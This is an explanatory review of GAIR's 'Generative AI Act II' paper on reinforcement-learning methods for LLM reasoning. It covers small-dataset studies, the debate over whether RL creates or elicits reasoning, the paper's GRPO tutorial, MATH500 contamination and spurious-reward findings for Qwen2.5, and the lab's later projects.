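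GRPO can encourage overthinking because it divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Dr. GRPO, another variant, removes this division and the division by the standard deviation.

Most recipes in the table are supported by only one or two studies, so developers should treat them as ideas to test on their own model.

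### How many problems a model needs

Findings on how much training data is needed seem to conflict. In reinforcement learning, Open-Reasoner-Zero found that accuracy and response length kept rising with 57K problems but levelled off with 7.5K. In supervised fine-tuning, s1 found that 1K selected examples did almost as well as the full 59K. GAIR's studies, LIMO and LIMR, both favour small datasets.

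In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed those that a small model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that much stronger reasoning models often failed. This left 817. For each problem, they collected solutions written by people and models and selected one that was well organised and had frequent self-checks.

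Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, from 16.5% to 57.1%. The fine-tuned model averaged 72.8% over ten benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on 114,000 examples from another collection. Preparing so few examples still takes a lot of work, because the method needs a huge pool of problems and strong reasoning models to filter them and write solutions. For a later version, described by Hariri and colleagues, three reasoning models wrote the candidate solutions, and the lab kept the best 800 examples.

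The base model also matters. The same 817 examples brought Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker pretraining data, to only 10.0% on AIME. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that high-quality datasets lose some of their advantage as models become more capable, so the benefit of careful selection may not last.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, selected problems for reinforcement learning by how the model learned them. They recorded the reward rᵢᵏ for problem i in each pass k through the data and compared it with the average reward r̄ᵏ over all problems:

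sᵢ = 1 − Σₖ(rᵢᵏ − r̄ᵏ)² / Σₖ(1 − r̄ᵏ)².

A problem whose rewards follow the average exactly scores 1, while a problem that the model always solves scores 0. Keeping problems that scored above 0.6 reduced a set of 8,523 to 1,389. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO (the table in "Generative AI Act II" lists GRPO) and compared it with other ways of training the same model:

| Training | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
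|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, full set | 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, random subset | 1,389 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, LIMR | 1,389 | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuning, LIMO | 817 | 15.8 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning, s1 | 1,000 | 15.8 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 38.0 |

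The random subset did much worse than LIMR's, so the selection helped. But the method first needs a training run on the full set to record the rewards, so it saves computation only in later runs. Researchers have also raised doubts about Qwen2.5's results on MATH500.

LIMR and Open-Reasoner-Zero conflict less than they seem to. LIMR's full set is about the size of the one on which Open-Reasoner-Zero's results levelled off. LIMR therefore shows that many problems in a set of that size add little, but not that 1,389 problems can replace 57K. Li and colleagues go further, suggesting that selection "rather than data scale" may be the key.

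The two kinds of training also use examples differently. A fine-tuning example contains a whole solution, so a few hundred can show a model how to reason at length if it has enough knowledge to do so. The weak results for LIMO and s1 in the table suggest that a 7B model may not have enough. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at each problem. Under GRPO, it learns nothing more from a problem once it always solves it, so longer training needs new problems.

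### Where records of thinking come from

Xia and colleagues expect training data to shift from the products of thought, such as finished articles, to records of the thinking itself. They call these records *cognition data* and name three sources:

- **Traces of human thinking.** Experts can think aloud while solving problems. Laboratory notebooks, drafts and the change histories of software projects also preserve false starts and revisions.
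- **Exploration by models.** Reinforcement learning can produce reasoning that no person wrote. Xia and colleagues compare this with AlphaGo's "Move 37", which puzzled expert Go players but proved effective.
- **Joint work.** A model can propose many solutions for experts to filter, or experts can write a few examples for a model to vary and extend.

Developers have mostly used existing models to generate the long reasoning they train on. Of the 30 datasets of long reasoning that "Generative AI Act II" lists, 25 come from distillation, and it describes none as a record of people thinking. Distillation is cheap, but a student model trained this way can hardly surpass its teacher. Human traces could be more useful in fields where no model reasons well yet, although "Generative AI Act II" reports no experiment comparing the three sources.

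### Does training create reasoning or draw it out?

Xia and colleagues write that models can "autonomously discover novel cognitive patterns" through reinforcement learning, but some of the evidence they cite suggests that the base model already had these patterns.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved substantially with reinforcement learning, while Llama soon levelled off under the same training. Qwen had shown habits such as checking its work before the training began. When the researchers trained Llama on synthetic examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved as much as Qwen. Reinforcement learning strengthened the habits when they were already present, but did not produce them in Llama in the original run.

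GAIR found a similar gap in a later study, *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.2-3B tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The team added a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, called *mid-training*, in which they trained Llama models on text rich in mathematics and reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

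Yue and colleagues tested the question more broadly, reasoning that a model with new abilities should solve problems that its base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts. They therefore compared Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, at large N. After 450 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Distillation from a stronger model did increase the range of problems a model could solve.

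Lucky guesses can distort such tests. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct responses to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, so guessing does not explain the whole result.

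Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average whenever correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. An 8B model judged the reasoning in the comparison, though they checked its reliability by hand. The comparison shows only that training makes valid reasoning more common, which could happen if training draws out an ability the base model already has.

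Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offered another explanation for the fall at large N. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise Pass@256 but still narrows the model's range of answers. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

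When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. It also shows a drawback of the standard recipe, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from these problems and DAPO filters them out.

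Zhang and colleagues made the clearest attempt to reconcile the two sides, using models whose training data they fully controlled. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO at several levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, GRPO raised accuracy but not Pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised Pass@128 on those and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning thus created new ability when the problems were slightly too hard for the base model. It's uncertain whether this holds for models thousands of times larger, whose pretraining data nobody can control so closely.

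Other studies, all from 2026, support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training modestly improved reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* describes models that used the intended strategy on their training tasks but fell back on a brittle alternative in harder, unfamiliar ones.

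### What the dispute means for cognition engineering

If reinforcement learning only draws out existing reasoning, the claim that models discover new ways of thinking is wrong, and Act II depends on pretraining more than its name suggests. GAIR's own LIMO study similarly describes reasoning as already "latent" in pretrained models. The case for test-time scaling would still hold, because the base models in these experiments needed hundreds of attempts to show what they could do, and making many attempts is itself a form of test-time scaling. Cognition engineering would then mean making rare successes reliable, which matters to users who want one answer.

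If training can create reasoning, then self-training, the paper's third foundation, becomes much stronger, and models could in principle go beyond both their pretraining and their human examples. The evidence so far supports this only under certain conditions. On familiar mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while new ability appears when developers choose problems just beyond what the model can already solve. Choosing problems is therefore a central part of the engineering, and developers have a reason to keep some of the hard questions that current recipes discard.

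## The tutorial, the shared resources and the lab's research direction

Section 9 of "Generative AI Act II" is a hands-on tutorial on reinforcement learning. Xia and colleagues use GRPO to train a small base model to reason at length about mathematics. The code is public, and a single script starts the training.

### The tutorial, step by step

The reader first copies the lab's repository and installs veRL, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning on language models, and vLLM, a program that generates text quickly. Xia and colleagues chose veRL for its ease of use, stability and efficiency, but elsewhere they describe its main rival, OpenRLHF, as more concise and easier for beginners to follow.

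The script trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 1.5 billion parameters. Readers can switch to the 3B or 7B version by changing one line. The tutorial strongly recommends base models over fine-tuned ones, saying they explore a wider range of solutions.

The training problems come from the NuminaMath, DeepScaleR and MATH datasets. The lab selected problems that challenge the model without being so hard that learning stalls. It uses a fixed prompt to tell the model to think first and then put its final answer in a LaTeX box, where a program can find it.

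Training then follows the usual GRPO cycle. vLLM generates several responses to each problem, and a reward function checks whether the last boxed answer in each is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. A match scores +1 and anything else scores −1. The program also calculates each response's probability under the current model and a frozen reference model, so that training can penalise the current model for drifting too far from the reference.

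The reward function printed in the paper is only a few lines long and doesn't check whether a response contains a box. A response without one would cause an error unless other code handles that case.

### What a reader with modest hardware can learn

Full training with the common Adam optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting memory for the text being processed. The 1.5B model therefore needs about 24 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics card, and the 7B model needs about 120 gigabytes, which usually requires several cards.

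At the smaller size, a reader can change one setting at a time and see the effect. The script's settings include the number of answers per problem, the sampling randomness, the batch sizes and the strength of the penalty for drifting. The most useful number to watch is the share of problems with both right and wrong answers, because the others give GRPO no training signal. If a model solves 3% of problems on average and answers each one eight times, at least 78% of the groups will contain no correct answer.

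A small model is less suitable for studying how elaborate reasoning develops. Xia and colleagues note that researchers have had limited success reproducing DeepSeek-R1-Zero's behaviour on hard tasks in models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, unless they first fine-tune the model on long chains of thought, a step the tutorial skips.

### A rising curve without a comparison

The tutorial presents its result in a figure. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rises during training, as does response length on the training problems. The text describes accuracy as increasing "markedly" but reports no scores, repeated runs or control, and it identifies the model only as "Qwen-Base".

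The figure shows that the code runs and that something improves. It is harder to tell whether the model has learned to reason better, because two 2025 studies found problems with using this test on this model.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 had been trained on the MATH500 problems by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics version, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 21.2% for the general Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of problems released in May 2025, after these models, all three scored zero.

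Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems after seeing only that first 60%. This is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that test problems were in the training data. Run-Ze Fan and Pengfei Liu, who both co-wrote "Generative AI Act II", had already co-written a 2024 study that reported signs that some benchmarks had leaked into the training data of language models, including early versions of Qwen.

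Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, changed the reward instead. They trained models with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, one of the tutorial's sources, using five kinds of reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH500 and improved with all of them:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
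| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models tested, rewarding anything other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. AIME has 30 questions, so the largest gain amounts to less than two questions.

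Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tutorial's default model. It improved clearly when they rewarded wrong answers or any boxed answer, though smaller models generally gained less from random rewards. A rising MATH500 curve for this model is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the correct answers. Neither study tested exactly what the tutorial does. Wu and colleagues tested no 1.5B model, and neither study tested Qwen2.5-3B.

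### Why worthless rewards can help

Part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH500 with its official chat template, which formats each question as a conversation, and 72.2% without it. Removing the template added 21.6 points without any training, almost the same as the gain from random rewards in the other study. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.0% to 67.6%.

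The default model is sensitive to prompts too. In Shao and colleagues' setup, it scored 3.0% before training, but 13.0% when they made each response begin with a sentence about using Python. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat giving the untrained model a few worked examples, which requires no training.

Clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, is another possible cause. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, so without clipping they should have no net effect. Once the probability is outside the permitted range, clipping blocks pushes that would move it further out but allows those that bring it back.

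Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85% and a clipping limit of 20%. The lower bound is 68% and the upper bound is 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore limit decreases in the token's probability but not increases. Over many updates, this makes the model more likely to write what it already tends to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains over 650 steps. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. Readers can try a version of this experiment with the tutorial's code by setting the update batch size equal to the sampling batch size. The program then makes only one update per batch of answers, so clipping never takes effect.

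Clipping strengthens different behaviors in different models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it, and those answers were correct far more often than the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. An increase in code can't explain the tutorial's result, however, because Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote any. For Qwen2.5-7B, 39.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 61.5% of those without, and most of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code.

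Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards mainly to contamination. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen, and rewarded answers for being close to the correct value. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding worse answers quickly ruined its performance.

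They conclude that this rules out the rival explanation that Qwen is simply strong at mathematics, but the test isn't enough to show that. Long sums with awkward decimals require different skills from competition problems, so the model may have had no useful behaviour on those sums for random rewards to strengthen. Their account of clipping also applies to any token to which the model assigns a high probability, whether it memorised the answer or can work it out.

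Later research has not settled the matter. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a model of how spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, which suggests that the prompt itself can bring out useful behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and leaves the question open, but warns that a test released before the model can make any reward look useful.

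### A control that would settle it

The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including worthless rewards as a control. For the tutorial, that would mean four conditions with the same model and problems:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No training, but the best prompt and a few worked examples | What the model can already do |
| Training that rewards any boxed answer | The effect of learning the format |
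| Training with random rewards | The strengthening of existing habits |
| Training that rewards correct answers | All of these, plus learning from correctness |

Each trained condition needs several runs with different random seeds. The reader should test every model on MATH500 and on a few hundred problems written after Qwen2.5's release. Even with 500 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a small test would miss modest differences.

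If only the correct-answer reward produces a clear gain on the new problems, the model has learned from correctness. If all three rewards raise its score by similar amounts, training has mostly brought out abilities the model already had. A gain on MATH500 that disappears on the new problems would point to memorisation. Repeating the experiment with a Llama or OLMo model would show whether the result depends on Qwen. A small research group could run all these tests with a 1.5B model, and adding them would make the tutorial much better at teaching how to do such experiments.

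### The chart, the paper list and the datasets

"Generative AI Act II" also includes a flow chart for developers who want to apply test-time scaling in their own field. Chapters on eight areas support it: mathematics, code, images and video, agents, robotics, safety, document retrieval, and evaluation. These chapters are often more useful than the chart because they describe where methods fail. According to the retrieval chapter, for example, rewards designed for short factual answers may not suit tasks that require detailed explanations.

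The list of more than 300 papers comes with timelines that sort work by scaling method and type of training. Xia and colleagues promise regular updates on the project page. Readers who rely on the list may want to check the dates of its newest entries, because several important findings about reinforcement learning appeared within months of the paper.

The table of 30 long chain-of-thought datasets gives the subject, size, source and download links for each. Sizes range from about 300 examples to a million. Most cover mathematics, code or science, but others cover medicine, safety, video and robotics.

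The table also shows that DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reasoning for 16 of the 30 datasets. A developer who combines several of these may get many more problems but little variety in reasoning, and any recurring flaws in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning will appear throughout.

### What the paper takes from the lab's earlier projects

GAIR had been working on these ideas for months before it named them cognition engineering. Its O1 Replication Journey, a series of reports that began in October 2024, tried to reproduce OpenAI's o1 in public. In the first part, Yiwei Qin, Xuefeng Li and colleagues introduced *journey learning*, which trains a model on the whole path to a solution, including mistakes and backtracking. They contrasted this with *shortcut learning*, which trains it only on the direct route. With 327 training examples, journey learning beat conventional fine-tuning by more than 8 percentage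 points on MATH. The emphasis in "Generative AI Act II" on thought processes over finished products comes from this work.

In the second part, Zhen Huang, Haoyang Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of reasoning chains distilled from o1, and it beat o1-preview on AIME. They also warned that relying on distillation could discourage researchers from developing new methods. The dataset table suggests that much of the field still used distillation, which is easier.

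Other projects gave models something to act on. "Generative AI Act II" arranges training environments by complexity, from text alone through code interpreters and web browsers to whole computers and the physical world. The lab had already built systems for three of these levels:

- **Code interpreters.** In *ToRL* (2025), Xuefeng Li, Haoyang Zou and Pengfei Liu let Qwen2.5-Math models run code during reinforcement learning. Their 7B model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 points more than with reinforcement learning alone.
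- **The web.** In *DeepResearcher* (2025), Yuxiang Zheng, Dayuan Fu and colleagues, including Liu, trained an agent by reinforcement learning with live web searches. It beat systems based on prompting by up to 28.9 points.
- **Whole computers.** In *PC Agent* (2024), Yanheng He, Jiahe Jin and colleagues, again including Liu, recorded people's actions on a computer and had a model fill in the reasoning behind them. After training on 133 such records, the agent could handle tasks of up to 50 steps.

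ToRL is especially interesting in light of the findings on spurious rewards, because Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write Python and guess the output, and ToRL gave it the real output. PC Agent is the closest of these projects to the human "cognition data" that "Generative AI Act II" proposes, but even there, only the actions came from people, and a model generated the thoughts.

### The thesis restated

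Later in 2025, Pengfei Liu and Pengrui Lu presented the argument to a wider computing audience in a magazine of the China Computer Federation. In *Cognition Engineering* (2025), they call the first act "Knowledge Engineering" but keep the original dates and nearly the same three causes. They write that models can now reason for minutes to hundreds of hours.

The article names five consequences:

1. Models learn more from less data.
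2. Developers combine pretraining and reinforcement learning more closely.
3. Developers concentrate on collecting records of thinking.
4. Models do better on complex, real-world tasks.
5. Interaction becomes a normal part of how an intelligent system works.

The second consequence corrects the original argument. "Generative AI Act II" describes computation moving away from pretraining, but closer coupling means that success in one stage depends on the other. The evidence from Qwen and Llama supports this later view. The LIMO and LIMR experiments showed that the first consequence holds only under certain conditions.

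### What the lab did next

The paper's future directions include pretraining on thought processes, better environments and rewards for agents, and scientific discovery. The lab has since worked on all three, though to different degrees.

In June 2025, *OctoThinker*, by Wang and colleagues, took up the first with its mid-training stage. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), another project involving Liu, applied a similar idea to software engineering, using records of agents searching, editing and testing code. Both start from existing base models, so neither tests the effect of learning from thought processes throughout pretraining.

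The lab gave agents the most attention. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), He, Jin and Liu started with 312 recorded human tasks and used a stronger model to suggest alternative actions. The resulting agent more than doubled its base model's score on a test of Windows tasks. *LIMI* (2025), by Yang Xiao, Mohan Jiang and colleagues, extended the lab's "less is more" argument to agents. Fine-tuning on 78 examples raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench from 45.1% to 73.5%. The lab designed that benchmark, so results on other groups' tests are better evidence of general ability.

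The lab pursued scientific discovery within AI research itself. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by Yixiu Liu, Yang Nan and colleagues, describes a system that proposed, coded and tested new model designs. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 designs that the team considered state of the art among models with *linear attention*, a way of processing long texts with less computation. The team also tried one of the Act II paper's ideas about rewards by combining test scores with another model's judgement of each design. Every experiment ran on a computer and returned a score, which makes this a much easier setting for automated discovery than a chemistry or biology laboratory.

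These later projects mostly judge a system by the tasks it completes or the scores it reaches. That is a sensible way to build useful agents, but it leaves out the paper's proposal to measure thinking directly, including how deeply a model reasons and how efficiently it backtracks.
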